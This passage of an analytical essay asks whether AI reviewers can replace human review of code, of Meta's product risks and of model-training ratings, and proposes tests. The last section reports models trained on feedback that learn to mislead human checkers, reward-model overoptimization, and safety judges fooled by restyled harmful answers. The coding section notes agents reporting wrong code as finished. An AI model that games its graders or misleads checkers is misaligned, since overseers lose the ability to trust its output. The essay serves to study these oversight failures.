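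The argument is strong if human review catches little and agents catch at least as much, but Monperrus reports no new experiment. He cites the 2015 Microsoft paper, which long predates coding agents, for the claim that people rubber-stamp AI-written code. He also lists comparing agents with people on known defects as a question for future research, although his conclusion depends on the answer.

His replacements for the other purposes of review are also untested. Agents could explain each change in writing, but he cites no evidence that developers who read the explanations would know the code as well as a reviewer does. He points out that automated tests already block releases without a named person accountable for every verdict. That is true, but many teams run those tests in addition to a colleague's approval.

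### How people review AI-written code

The most detailed evidence on rubber-stamping comes from a software company that set out in June 2025 to double its merged pull requests per engineer with AI. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tracks 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests there from January 2024 to April 2026. The company reached its target in the tenth month. By then it attributed about 90% of pull requests to AI in its own labels.

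| Share of pull requests | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed by a person who wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| Reviewed by AI | 19% | 84% |

Among pull requests that a person reviewed, the share with a written comment fell from about 44% to 31%. That fits Monperrus's prediction, but reviewers were not more lenient with AI-written code than with other code. After adjusting for the developer, the month and the size of the change, He and colleagues found that AI-written pull requests received about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer from first review to merge. The share more likely fell because each reviewer had twice as many pull requests to handle.

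*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports a similar result from 224 organisations that work on AI. By June 2026, human comments per thousand lines had fallen to 36% of their early-2024 level for AI-assisted changes and to 46% for other changes. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more rounds of review with AI-generated code than with human-written code.

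*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) found that most AI-generated pull requests in its GitHub data received no review, and that AI agents dominated reviews of the rest.

These studies count reviews and comments, not missed defects. A reviewer can read a change carefully and approve it without comment, or discuss it at length and still miss the one serious bug. If reviewers are overloaded, a team could also give each of them fewer changes to read, an option Monperrus mostly doesn't discuss.

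### AI reviewers tested on known bugs

*(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) tests AI reviewers directly, using 1,000 changes from the history of 98 open-source projects. Each change had a known bug. Human reviewers caught half of the bugs before the merge, and the other half were fixed after it. The AI agents reviewed the original changes without being told that there was a bug, and ranked their findings by severity. A panel of three language models then checked whether the top five findings included the known bug.

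The best agent, running on Claude Opus 5, found 79.6% of the bugs that people had caught and 64.2% of those they had missed. Overall, it found 71.9% of the bugs, compared with 47.7% for a model released about five months earlier. A review cost about $3.

The human reviewers' score on this benchmark is 50%, but only because Yang and colleagues chose equal numbers of caught and missed bugs. A fairer comparison treats the human rate as unknown. If people catch a share *h* of all bugs, the agent catches

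0.796*h* + 0.642(1 − *h*).

The agent's overall catch rate is higher than *h*, the share of bugs that human reviewers catch, whenever *h* is below about 76%. If the research that Monperrus cites is right, few human reviewers do that well, so the agent would probably have caught more of these bugs than colleagues did. But it would have missed one in five of the bugs that colleagues caught. If *h* is 50%, the person and the agent together would catch 82.1% of the bugs.

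Every change in the benchmark contained a bug, so the benchmark can't measure a false-alarm rate. The best agent listed about six findings per change. Detection fell by up to 25.5% on 800 changes from two private repositories at a large company. In those repositories, 22.8% of the bugs were visible in the change itself, compared with 46.1% in the open-source projects. Some of the open-source fixes may also have been in the models' training data.

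AI reviewers did far worse on code that AI had written. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) had ten models carry out programming requests based on real projects, and used hidden tests to check which results were correct. Each model then reviewed 2,180 of the results, half of them wrong, and could write and run its own tests. The verdicts were right 53% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

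Seven of the models accepted between 77% and 95% of the wrong code. The other three were stricter, but they rejected between 41% and 58% of the correct code. Each model can be scored as the share of wrong code it rejected plus the share of correct code it accepted, minus 1, so that guessing scores 0 and perfect judgement scores 1. No model scored above 0.15.

Results on the two benchmarks differ partly because an agent in the first only had to list the bug among five findings, while in the second it had to accept or reject the code. The mistakes also differed. The first benchmark's changes go back to 2015, so people presumably wrote most of them. In the second, an AI had written and tested the faulty code and reported it as finished, so the easy mistakes were already gone. A miss rate measured on human mistakes could therefore be much too low for a company whose agents both write and review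 code.

### Why a stable revert rate proves little

At the company that doubled its output, the share of pull requests that undid an earlier change fell slightly. If AI review were letting many more defects through, one might expect that share to rise.

But a defect leads to a revert only if somebody notices it, traces it to a particular change and undoes that change instead of patching it. A security hole can go unnoticed for years. Teams also revert changes for reasons unrelated to defects. Suppose 50 of 1,000 merged changes are defective, and the team reverts 5 of those and 15 others. If weaker review doubles the number of defective changes to 100 and the team still reverts one in ten of them, total reverts rise only from 20 to 25, or from 2% to 2.5% of merged changes.

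A stable share can also mean a larger absolute number. He and colleagues estimate that reverts per developer rose 1.4-fold with AI use, while all pull requests rose 1.8-fold. They also checked whether developers opened more bug fixes shortly after merging AI-written changes. They found no increase, but could not link a fix to the change that caused the bug. They conclude that quality did not drop suddenly, and their measures do not support a stronger conclusion. AI writing and AI review also grew together at the company, so the data cannot separate the effect of replacing reviewers from the effect of AI-written code.

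*From Human-Centric to Agentic Code Review*, a study of 1.02 million pull requests in 207 projects, found that AI agents were associated with faster review decisions but not with better review quality. Monperrus recommends tracking defects that escape review and the share of planted defects that the reviewer catches. A team could measure the escaped defects by tracing production incidents back to the changes that caused them.

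### When author and reviewer make the same mistakes

Suppose an author makes an error in 10% of changes and a reviewer misses 10% of errors. If the reviewer is no more likely to miss this author's errors than anyone else's, 1% of changes (10% × 10%) are wrong and get through. If the reviewer misses half of this author's errors, that rises to 5% of changes. With the seven lenient models in Cuadron and Gupta's test, the figure would be between 7.7% and 9.5%.

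The escape rate therefore depends on how often the reviewer misses this particular author's errors, which an average miss rate on a mixed test set doesn't measure. Engineers call the failure of two safeguards from a single cause a common-cause failure. Here the cause might be a gap in the training data both models learned from.

People share blind spots too. Engineers once hoped to make software reliable by having separate teams write the same program and letting the versions vote on each answer. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether such versions fail independently. Students at two universities, who were told not to discuss the work with each other, wrote 27 versions of a program that decides whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Each version had to pass 200 tests before Knight and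 Leveson ran it on a million more.

Six of the programs never failed, and the rest were right on more than 99% of the tests. But two or more programs failed on the same test far more often than they would have if their failures were independent, and on some tests eight failed. Knight and Leveson had suspected this would happen, because some parts of a problem are harder than others and people tend to make mistakes in the same places.

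Programs written by AI also fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with 48 programs written by agents from several companies. At least two programs failed together on 429 of the million tests, compared with about 115 expected under independence. Many of these failures came from hard or ambiguous parts of the specification, which every agent had to read. Majority voting among three programs still cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131.

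Language models also share errors on simpler tasks. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. Models from the same company agreed more. More accurate models also agreed more, even when they came from different companies, which suggests that better models will make fewer errors but share a larger proportion of them.

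Kim and colleagues also used models to grade other models' answers. A grader accepts a wrong answer if it would have given the same one, so the graders overstated the accuracy of weaker models, especially those from the grader's own company. Code review differs from multiple-choice questions, but a reviewer that shares the code author's misunderstanding will likewise accept the resulting mistake.

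A model can still find some of its own mistakes. *Broken by Default* (2026) asked models to look for security vulnerabilities in 89 pieces of their own code, all mathematically proven to be vulnerable. The models flagged 70. Because the test included no safe code, it could not measure how often they would flag safe code by mistake.

### Using a different model as the reviewer

One possible remedy is to have a model from another company review the code. *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 116 programming problems. The reviewer read the author's program and returned a final version, without running any code. The table shows the share of final programs that passed all tests.

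| Author | No review | Reviewed by Claude Opus 4.7 | Reviewed by GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.4% | 91.4% | 82.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 71.6% | 89.7% | 84.5% |

Claude's review improved GPT-5.5's programs more than GPT-5.5's own review did. But GPT-5.5's review made Claude's programs worse overall, fixing 3 and breaking 13. Claude also did slightly better working alone than correcting GPT-5.5's programs. The reviewer's skill seems to have mattered at least as much as its independence.

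Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, tested reviews on 150 errors planted in 30 documents and programs written by Claude, with similarly ambiguous results. Two reviews by Claude found 42.7% of the errors, while one by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 found 56.7%. But two reviews by GPT-5.4 did nearly as well as the mixed pair, so the gain may have come from using a better reviewer rather than from mixing models. Claude and GPT-5.4 also tended to miss the same errors. If their misses had been independent, the pair would have found about 64%, judging by their separate results. Only ten of the 30 items were programs, and nobody checked the automatic scoring by hand.

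A team should therefore choose a reviewer by testing it on errors that the team's coding agent makes. It is reasonable to start with reviewers from a different brand, but a different brand is weak evidence that the reviewer is independent of the agent.

### Tests and proofs

Running the code can expose errors that both author and reviewer overlooked, but an agent that misreads a request will probably write tests that confirm its misreading. In Cuadron and Gupta's experiment, the agents' own tests barely reduced the chance of a mistake.

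Outside checks helped more. Cuadron and Gupta gave agents series of 20 requests, each building on the code from the last. On their own, the agents completed 51% of the series. When they were told that a request had failed and given one chance to repair it, they completed 59%. Telling them which test had failed worked better than repeating that something was wrong. The tests, which were hidden from the agents, came from the projects' original developers, so a company would need somebody other than the coding agent to write equivalent ones, ideally the person who asked for the change.

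A mathematical proof can cover every possible input, which tests cannot. In *Broken by Default*, proofs had established all 89 vulnerabilities, including the 19 that the models missed in review. But as with aircraft requirements, a proof cannot show that the specification is right. If the specification is ambiguous, the author and reviewer may misread it in the same way, and the proof may be based on that misreading.

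### People reviewing a random sample

Monperrus proposes that people step in when agents are uncertain or a change crosses a risk threshold. This works for errors that make the agents uncertain. When the agent that wrote the code and the agent reviewing it both miss the same kind of error, both are likely to be confident, and a change that looks routine never reaches a person. People would see some of these changes if they reviewed a random sample of approved ones.

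If people examine 300 randomly chosen changes that the AI has approved and find no defects, the 3/*n* rule puts the share of defective changes below 1% at 95% confidence, assuming the reviewers catch every defect. If they catch only a share *d* of defects, the limit rises to 3/(*nd*), which is 2% for reviewers who catch half. The team can estimate *d* by planting known defects in the sample, which also gives reviewers a reason to keep reading carefully.

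Three hundred changes would be about 4% of an average month's changes at the company that He and colleagues studied, so reviewing that many is realistic. But sampling measures protection and provides little of it, because the other 96% of changes get no human review. Sampling preserves the safety function only if the team decides in advance what defect rate will bring human reviewers back, and keeps enough people who know the code well enough to review it.

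## Meta: automated review of product risks

A feature without bugs can still harm people. For example, a map that shows users where their friends are might help a violent ex-partner find someone. Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, therefore reviews new features before launch for risks to privacy and safety, including harm to minors and the spread of violent or false content. Until 2025, people did nearly all of this work. Meta has since automated much of it, but has released almost no evidence of how well the automated reviews work.

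### The order behind the privacy reviews

Meta must review privacy risks under an order from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency. The company, then called Facebook, settled with the agency in 2012 over its handling of personal data. The government later accused the company of breaking that settlement, and it paid $5 billion. The FTC's *Order Modifying Prior Decision and Order* (2020) requires a privacy review before the company introduces any new or modified product. The company must record whether it approved the product, approved it with conditions or rejected it. For riskier launches, such as completely new products and products for minors, it must also list any known safeguards it decided not to use and explain why.

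The provisions on these reviews do not require a human reviewer. They also cover only personal data, so a feature could comply with all of them even if it kept teenagers awake all night.

### Conflicting accounts of the change

Allyn and Bond (2025) reported in *Meta plans to replace humans with AI* that Meta planned to automate up to 90% of its risk assessments, citing internal documents obtained by the US broadcaster NPR. Previously, risk assessors had to approve an update before it could reach billions of users. Under the plan, a product team would fill in a questionnaire, usually get an "instant decision" listing risks and requirements, and confirm for itself that it had met the requirements. People would review some projects, such as those with new risks, but the product team would decide when to ask them.

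Meta replied that it was automating only "low-risk decisions" and auditing the results. Its deputy chief privacy officer, Rob Sherman, told the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, that "AI is not making risk decisions at Meta". But Sherman confirmed that the process included the questionnaire and the instant decision, and said it would initially cover youth protection and safety as well as privacy.

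In a third account, *How AI Is Ushering in the Next Era of Risk Review* (March 2026), Protti, Meta's chief compliance and privacy officer for products, wrote that AI usually makes a first pass while experts double-check for accuracy and concentrate on novel and high-impact cases.

| | NPR, May 2025 | Meta, mid-2025 | Meta, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who handles a routine case | An AI-driven system, then the product team | Software that applies rules written by people | AI first, with experts double-checking |
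| Who sends a case to the experts | The product team | The system, if it flags an issue or no rule covers it | Not specified |

The dispute is partly about what counts as a "decision". If a team can launch once it meets the listed requirements, nobody outside the team has judged that particular launch, even if humans wrote all the rules.

Protti does not say whether experts double-check every first pass or only some. If they check every one thoroughly, the AI is an assistant, but if they check only a sample, most launches have no independent human reviewer. Meta's *Privacy progress update* gives an average of 1,800 reviews a month, so checking them all would take a large staff. But in October 2025 the company cut more than 100 jobs in its risk and privacy teams, according to Radical Compliance's *Facebook Cuts 100+ in Privacy, Risk Teams*. Bloomberg Government's *AI Automation for Privacy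 Compliance Brings Set of Risks* (2025) reported that Meta declined to say how many people still worked on privacy compliance. Protti writes that the goal is to make manual processes "the fallback — not the default", which suggests that experts do not check everything.

### From questionnaire to launch

Taken together, Meta's descriptions suggest roughly this process:

1. The product team describes its project in a questionnaire. In the 2026 version, AI fills in part of the paperwork and scans the proposal and the code for problems.
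2. The system compares the project with hundreds of reusable requirements, such as deleting a user's data within a set time after a request.
3. It returns the risks it has found and the requirements that apply.
4. If it flags a difficult issue, or if no requirement covers the product, the case goes to experts.
5. The team meets the requirements and launches. Automated checks monitor whether the technical measures keep working.
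6. When experts decide a new kind of case, Meta turns their decision into a requirement for later projects.

A language model that must judge which rules apply to a new product from its description is much harder to test than a system that only applies fixed rules to fixed answers. The simpler system would be as easy to test as the coding-standard checker in aviation.

### Routing is a safety function too

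Suppose an Instagram team builds a feature that suggests nearby study partners. The team reports on the questionnaire that the feature uses location data, and the system requires the team to get users' consent and delete the data after 30 days. The questionnaire has no question about whether an adult could pose as a student to find out where a teenager studies, so the system labels the project routine. The team meets the requirements and launches the feature without an expert reviewing it.

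Sending products that existing rules don't cover to experts works when the product is obviously new, as with a new type of headset. The study feature is harder to recognise as new because existing rules cover each of its parts, and the danger comes from combining them. The product team may not have thought of this danger, and its desire to launch makes it less likely to notice. Scanning the code shows what a feature does with less reliance on the team's answers, but it doesn't show how strangers will abuse the feature.

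The step that sorts cases therefore has a miss rate of its own, the share of risky projects that it labels routine. If it sends a share *s* of risky projects to experts, the overall miss rate is

*s* × (experts' miss rate) + (1 − *s*) × (automated path's miss rate).

Suppose 40 of the 1,800 projects in a month carry a serious risk. When people reviewed every project, they missed 20% of these, or 8. Now the system sends 30 of the 40 to experts, who have more time for each and miss only 10%, or 3. It labels the other 10 routine, and the standard requirements remove the danger in 2 of them. In total, 11 risky projects launch, 3 more than before, even though the experts miss risks half as often as the earlier reviewers did. To match the old process, the system would have to send the experts at least 86% of the risky projects.

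The sorting step determines which decisions count as low-risk, so Meta's assurance that it automates only those decisions doesn't establish that the automation is safe. If the system labelled 1,620 projects routine, including those 10, Meta could truthfully say that more than 99% of those projects were harmless. In the Swedish breast screening trial, AI also sorted the cases, but a radiologist still read every mammogram.

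### Speed, consistency and coverage

Meta argues that automation makes reviews faster, more consistent and broader. No reviewer can remember all of the world's hundreds of data protection laws. Software can also find a problem while engineers are still writing the code, when it is easy to fix. These are real advantages for known risks with known remedies. Katie Harbath, who worked on public policy at Facebook for ten years, told NPR that companies need AI to combine speed with quality, but that people must oversee it.

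Consistency can also repeat a mistake across projects. When one reviewer forgets to ask about strangers, a colleague may remember on the next project, but if the requirements omit the question, every similar project can pass without that check.

Zvika Krieger, Meta's director of responsible innovation until 2022, objected that most engineers are not privacy experts and have little incentive to become experts. He said some earlier self-assessments had turned into box-checking and missed significant risks. Meta says on its website that privacy is a core part of engineers' performance evaluations, which may help, but NPR reported that the company also evaluates product teams on how quickly they launch products.

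Schroeder and Tobin-Miyaji (2025) raise a different objection in *Does Meta Care About User Safety?*, written for the privacy group EPIC. They argue that AI only reproduces patterns, so a model trained on Meta's past approvals would repeat past mistakes and could not identify new risks. The claim about new risks is too strong, since AI models now find software bugs that human reviewers missed. Sherman also described rules written by people, not a model trained on approvals. But the warning about past approvals matters for testing, because a system that agrees with Meta's old decisions may repeat the mistakes in them.

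Schroeder and Tobin-Miyaji's own example shows that the standard of human review was not always high. Meta's legal, policy and engineering staff, including its chief ethicist, had approved a document that let chatbots hold "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. The Molly Rose Foundation, a British charity, later said that Meta's risk assessment had failed to identify harm from its chatbots, but did not say whether people or software had done the assessment.

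In Molly Rose Foundation's *Risk assessment processes and the Online Safety Act* (2025), campaigners asked Ofcom, the British communications regulator, to declare that mostly automated assessments would not normally meet the legal standard of "suitable and sufficient". They also suggested that Meta should assess the risks of changing its review process, much as aircraft developers analyse the impact of a change. According to Figueiredo's *Meta denies using AI in risk decisions after UK groups raise concern* (2025), Ofcom replied that the staff who completed, reviewed and approved an assessment must sign it. A signature shows who is accountable, but the signer may not have looked for anything the software missed.

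### What Meta has published

No public comparison of Meta's automated and human reviews appears to exist. Protti's 2026 article describes the new process as more accurate but reports no test, miss rate or false-alarm rate. The memo about the job cuts also claimed "more accurate and reliable compliance outcomes". Meta has not released results from the audits of automated decisions it mentioned in 2025, though those audits should have produced some figures.

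Meta has disclosed more about content moderation, where reviewers judge users' posts and accounts. Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* reports that AI cut user reports of high-profile impersonation by 80%. In June 2026, *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* (Hutchinson, 2026) reported a plan for these moderation reviewers, and its 90% is a different figure from the 90% in NPR's documents. Results from moderation are weak evidence about product reviews, because a user may report a fake celebrity within hours, but nobody can report a danger that the product team overlooked until it has done some harm.

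Outsiders may have better evidence on the privacy reviews. The FTC's order requires an independent assessor to examine the privacy program every two years. The assessor must identify the sampling and testing behind each finding, and may not rely primarily on what managers say. If Meta changes a safeguard during an assessment period, the assessor must evaluate the new version separately. The order lists the privacy review among the safeguards, so automating it should count as such a change. Meta must send these assessments to the FTC. But in November 2026 Meta's lawyer argued that a federal court, not the FTC, has exclusive jurisdiction over the settlement, according to Law360's *Meta Says DC Fed. Court Has Oversight Of FTC Settlement*.

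A second auditor will examine protections for teenagers. *Meta pledges to overhaul kids' safety protections, pay $17 billion* (Smalley, 2026) reports that Meta agreed in August 2026 to pay $17 billion to settle claims by nearly every US state that it had hidden findings about how addictive its apps were. The auditor will have access to Meta's data, systems and staff, and the public will get summaries, according to *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (JURIST, 2026). The Alabama Attorney General's Office says the auditor and the states will assess both whether Meta has introduced the new features and whether they work. This demanding standard applies to the promised teen features, not to the process that reviews everything else Meta launches.

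### A test Meta could run

Meta could compare its automated reviews with human ones in four ways, none of which requires new technology.

**Replaying old reviews.** Testers would give the system past proposals as they stood on the day of the decision, and count how many of those that later did harm it flagged. The order has required Meta to document its privacy reviews since 2020, so Meta has plenty of material. But human reviewers let through nearly every launch that later did harm, so almost any system would look better than people on those cases, and the set also needs proposals that people stopped or changed. Because Meta turns past decisions into requirements, testers should use the requirements that existed at the time. A language model's training data may also include reports of the harm, which makes recent or little-known cases more informative.

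**Planting risks.** Experts would write realistic proposals that each contain a known danger, and a harmless version of each. Some dangers should be familiar, and others should arise only from an unusual combination of features. Product teams who don't know about the danger would fill in the questionnaires, because the test also examines their answers. If the system neither escalated nor fixed 30 of 300 risky proposals, its miss rate would be about 10%, with a 95% interval from roughly 7% to 14%. Meta's Privacy Red Team, which already looks for weaknesses in the company's processes, could help write the proposals.

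Meta could **run both reviews in parallel** for two months. People would review all 3,600 or so proposals without seeing the system's verdicts. Senior experts would then judge the cases where the two disagreed, without knowing which verdict was the system's. As with the government bids, agreement alone would prove little. Meta had people review nearly everything until 2025, so it could do so again for a short period.

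**Sampling the routine cases.** Each month after the parallel period, experts would fully review 100 projects chosen at random from those the system had passed as low-risk, ideally before launch. As with sampled code changes, finding no serious risk in three months of reviews (300 projects) would put the share of risky projects below about 1%. With 1,620 automated approvals a month, up to 48 risky projects could still launch each quarter, or 97 if the experts notice only half of the risks. Meta would also need a rule for when to restore full human review.

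### Harm that appears late or is never traced

Messenger Kids, Meta's messaging app for children under 13, launched in December 2017 with a promise that children could talk only to contacts their parents had approved. According to the FTC's proposed findings, coding errors let children join group chats and video calls with unapproved people, and Meta's false assurances continued until July 2019. A test that replayed the launch review a year later might have counted Messenger Kids as safe. The design as written was sound and the errors were in the code, so a reviewer who read only the proposal could not have caught them, but a scan of the code might have.

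Legal consequences can take longer still. Law360's *Meta Owes $25B After NM Data Privacy Trial* reported that in October 2026 a judge in New Mexico ordered Meta to pay $25 billion over false statements about privacy, including some made after the Cambridge Analytica scandal of the 2010s. Meta will probably have replaced its review system several times by the time a court establishes what went wrong with a launch.

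Delayed harm would also weaken a randomised trial. Suppose Meta assigned half of a year's 21,600 proposals to people and half to the automated system, and 1 in 100 launches in each half did serious harm. With 108 harmful launches on each side, the trial could rule out the automated system increasing harmful launches by more than about 31%. If Meta traced only a tenth of the harmful launches, each side would have about 11 to count, and the trial could not rule out that the automated system lets through twice as many as people do.

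Replaying old reviews has the same weakness, since it counts an approval as correct if the harm it allowed has not been discovered. Testers who plant risks don't have to wait, because they know the answers, but they can plant only dangers that somebody has already imagined. Parallel reviews and random samples rely on experts' judgement at the time, so they miss whatever the experts could not foresee.

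Some harm may come from several launches combined rather than from any single one. The teen settlement restricts night-time notifications, visible like counts and certain appearance-altering filters. A reviewer could reasonably have approved each of these features on its own, and both people and software would overlook the combined effect if they judged one launch at a time. Meta could detect some of this harm by withholding a group of new features from randomly chosen users for a year and comparing their sleep and wellbeing with everyone else's. This would not work for harm that takes more than a year to appear or that spreads to people who don't have the features.

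## Model training and research: AI judges in place of human raters

Companies that train language models have long paid people to compare a model's answers and say which is better. These raters' judgements shape how the finished model treats every user, though the raters never approve a product launch. Since 2022, AI judges have taken over part of this work. They also grade safety tests, and researchers have begun to examine whether AI judges could help choose which safety research to pursue.

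### How ratings shape a model

Suppose a parent asks a chatbot how much paracetamol a small child can take. Training on human ratings works roughly like this:

1. The model writes two answers. Answer A gives a dose based on the child's weight, and answer B gives the adult dose.
2. A rater picks the better answer.
3. After thousands of such choices, engineers train a second model, the reward model, to predict what raters prefer. It gives each answer a score *r*, and the predicted chance that a rater prefers A to B is 1/(1 + e^−(*r*A − *r*B)).
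4. The chatbot writes new answers, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring ones more likely. A penalty stops the chatbot from drifting too far from its starting point.

The rater's safety function is to mark down harmful answers so that the chatbot learns not to give them. If raters regularly overlook wrong doses of children's medicine, for example, the reward model learns not to penalize them, and the chatbot may tell parents the wrong dose.

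Anthropic automated the safety part of human raters' work first. In *Constitutional AI* (2022), people wrote a list of principles, and a model chose which of two answers followed them better. The model judged only harmlessness, while human raters still judged helpfulness.

In *RLAIF* (2023), Google researchers compared models trained on AI feedback with models trained on human feedback. On a summarising task, human evaluators preferred the AI-feedback model to an earlier baseline 71% of the time, and the human-feedback model 73% of the time. On a harmless-dialogue task, they rated 88% of the AI-feedback model's answers harmless, compared with 76% for the human-feedback model. This is better evidence than agreement between AI and human labels, because it compares the trained models themselves. However, the harmlessness ratings would not reflect any harm the evaluators missed.

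AI judges are now a routine part of training. For instance, a judge may score each answer against a written checklist, and the score is used directly as the reward. Companies rely on these judges most for tasks where a computer can't check the answer the way it can check a proof or run a program's tests.

### The alternative annotator test

Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, proposed a procedure for deciding when an AI may replace human raters. It needs at least three raters and usually 50 to 100 items that they have all labelled. It assumes that nobody knows the correct labels, so it uses the other raters as the standard:

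1. Leave out one rater.
2. For each item, calculate what share of the remaining raters agree with the AI, and what share agree with the person left out. Whoever has the larger share does better on that item. A tie counts in favour of both.
3. Calculate how often the AI did at least as well as the person, and how often the person did at least as well as the AI. The difference is the person's lead.
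4. Test whether the lead is reliably smaller than a cost allowance, ε. If it is, the AI wins against that rater.
5. Repeat this for every rater, with a statistical correction for running several tests.
6. Accept the AI if its winning rate, the share of raters it beats, is at least 50%.

The cost allowance is a non-inferiority margin based on the price of human work. Calderon and colleagues used 0.1 for crowd workers, 0.15 for skilled raters and 0.2 for experts. Because experts cost more, an AI can fall further short of an expert than of a crowd worker and still pass the comparison. That may suit a researcher who needs labels for restaurant reviews, but in safety work it allows the largest loss where the person probably provides the most protection. The European Medicines Agency rejects this kind of reasoning for medicines in its draft guideline.

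### An AI that calls everything safe

Suppose three experts, A, B and C, each label the same 100 chatbot answers as safe or unsafe. All three flag 10 answers as unsafe. A alone flags another 12, B alone another 6 and C alone one more. Nobody flags the remaining 71. The AI judge is broken and labels all 100 answers safe.

When A and the AI are each scored against B and C, A does better on the 10 answers that all three raters flagged, but the AI does better on the 12 that only A flagged, because it called them safe, as B and C did. A and the AI tie on the other 78.

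| Rater left out | AI does better | Rater does better | Rater's lead | AI wins with ε = 0.2? | AI wins with ε = 0.1? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 | 10 | −0.02 | Yes | Yes |
| B | 6 | 10 | +0.04 | Yes | No |
| C | 1 | 10 | +0.09 | Yes | No |

The AI missed every answer that the experts agreed was unsafe. With the allowance for experts, it still beats all three and passes with a winning rate of 100%. With the allowance for crowd workers, it beats only A and fails.

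Calderon and colleagues also propose a score for comparing judges, the average probability that the AI does at least as well as a randomly chosen rater. The broken judge scores 0.90, and the highest score in their main results is 0.94.

The paper advises researchers to report how well the raters agree with one another, to guard against comparisons with weak raters. That wouldn't expose the problem here, because the three experts' agreement, corrected for chance, is 0.54 (where 1 is perfect), about the same as among the real experts in one of the paper's datasets (0.53).

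The broken judge passes because unsafe answers are rare and the test gives every item equal weight. Anyone testing a safety judge should use Calderon and colleagues' modification for such imbalanced labels. Calculating the miss rate on the answers that all the raters flagged would also help. In this example, that rate is 100%.

*AltRA-Test* (2026) adapts the idea to projects where different people label different items. The test repeatedly draws a panel of human labels for each item and replaces one of them with the AI's label. The AI passes if agreement within the mixed panels is not much lower than within the all-human panels. Whether the broken judge would pass depends on the measure of agreement. Percentage agreement would fall only from 87% to 85%, but agreement corrected for chance would fall from 0.54 to 0.22.

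In both papers the outcome depended heavily on the task. AI models passed *AltRA-Test* in about half of the setups. Calderon and colleagues tried six models on ten datasets, and at least one model passed with some form of prompt on nine of them. Those models, such as GPT-4o, are now old, so their pass rates are weak evidence about current judges. The finding that results vary within a task will probably last longer. One dataset covered chatbots' emotional support for queer teenagers, rated on ten aspects. Every model passed on sensitivity but failed on four other aspects, often ones that needed emotional intelligence or an understanding of context. A company that tested only the average could replace human raters on all ten aspects, including the four that every model failed.

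Bavaresco (2025) also found that the reliability of AI judges varied with the property they judged, the expertise of the human raters, and whether a person or a model had written the text. The last factor matters because a judge used in model training mostly reads text written by models.

### Agreement and correctness

Calderon and colleagues prove that, for categorical labels such as yes or no, the judge that does best on their test always predicts the raters' majority vote. If all three experts overlook a wrong dose, an AI that also overlooks it gets full marks, while one that notices it scores worse than each of them. The test can therefore show that an AI reproduces the raters' judgement, but not that the judgement was right. It also can't distinguish an AI that is worse than people from one that is better in ways they don't recognise.

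This is a particular concern when the judge learned from human ratings or shares training data with the model it judges, since language models tend to make the same mistakes. As with the government bids, the remedy is to plant errors in some items, for example by changing the dose in a good medical answer.

Many safety evaluations now have one model answer dangerous requests and an AI judge count the harmful answers, so a judge that misses harm makes the tested model look safer than it is. *Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour and colleagues, 2025) tested commonly used safety judges and found that changing only the style of the answers raised the share of harmful answers they missed by up to 24 percentage points on the same dataset. When the researchers altered harmful answers to deceive the judges, some judges classified all of them as safe.

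A judge's miss rate, measured on answers in one style, may not hold for a new model that writes differently. An overall rate can also hide a serious gap, as it did for the mole-screening AI that performed worse on dark skin. A judge might catch nearly every insult but miss many instructions for making poison, so a team should set a separate miss-rate limit for each type of harm.

### A judge used as a training target

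An AI judge that is accurate enough for evaluating models can still be unsafe for training them, because a model trained on the judge's scores learns to produce whatever the judge overrates. In evaluation, the judge's errors affect only the results.

Suppose 2% of a model's answers contain an invented reference, and the judge scores these above all others. On a random sample, the judge is wrong about only 2% of answers, which most teams would accept. But suppose engineers generate *n* answers to each question and train the model on the one with the highest score. The chance that this answer contains an invented reference is 1 − 0.98ⁿ, which is 28% for 16 answers and 73% for 64. The same judge is therefore wrong much more often about the answers used for training than about a random sample.

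Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured this effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Human ratings at every stage would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on its ratings, and then optimised a chatbot against the smaller models. The chatbot's scores from the smaller models kept rising, while its score from the large model rose at first and then fell.

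When the researchers picked the best of *n* answers, the large model's score followed the curve

score = *d*(α − β*d*),

where *d* measures how far the selected answers have moved from the original model's, and α and β depend on the small reward model. The score peaks at *d* = α/2β. At twice that distance the whole improvement is gone, though the judge in use still reports progress. Larger reward models and more training data delayed the decline. Reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than guessing.

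Human raters are open to the same effect. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained models on human feedback and then asked people to check the answers under time pressure. The training made the models more convincing but no better at the tasks. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by 24 percentage points on reading questions and by 18 on programming problems. Replacing people with an AI judge therefore doesn't create the problem, but it may make it worse, because an AI judge is cheap enough to consult millions of times and has the same blind spots each time, whereas blind spots vary somewhat among human raters.

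Current models may show signs of this. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Mowshowitz (2026) gives a commentator's impression, without a measurement, that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra seems very good at pursuing what an AI grader will rate highly, which may not be what the user wanted.

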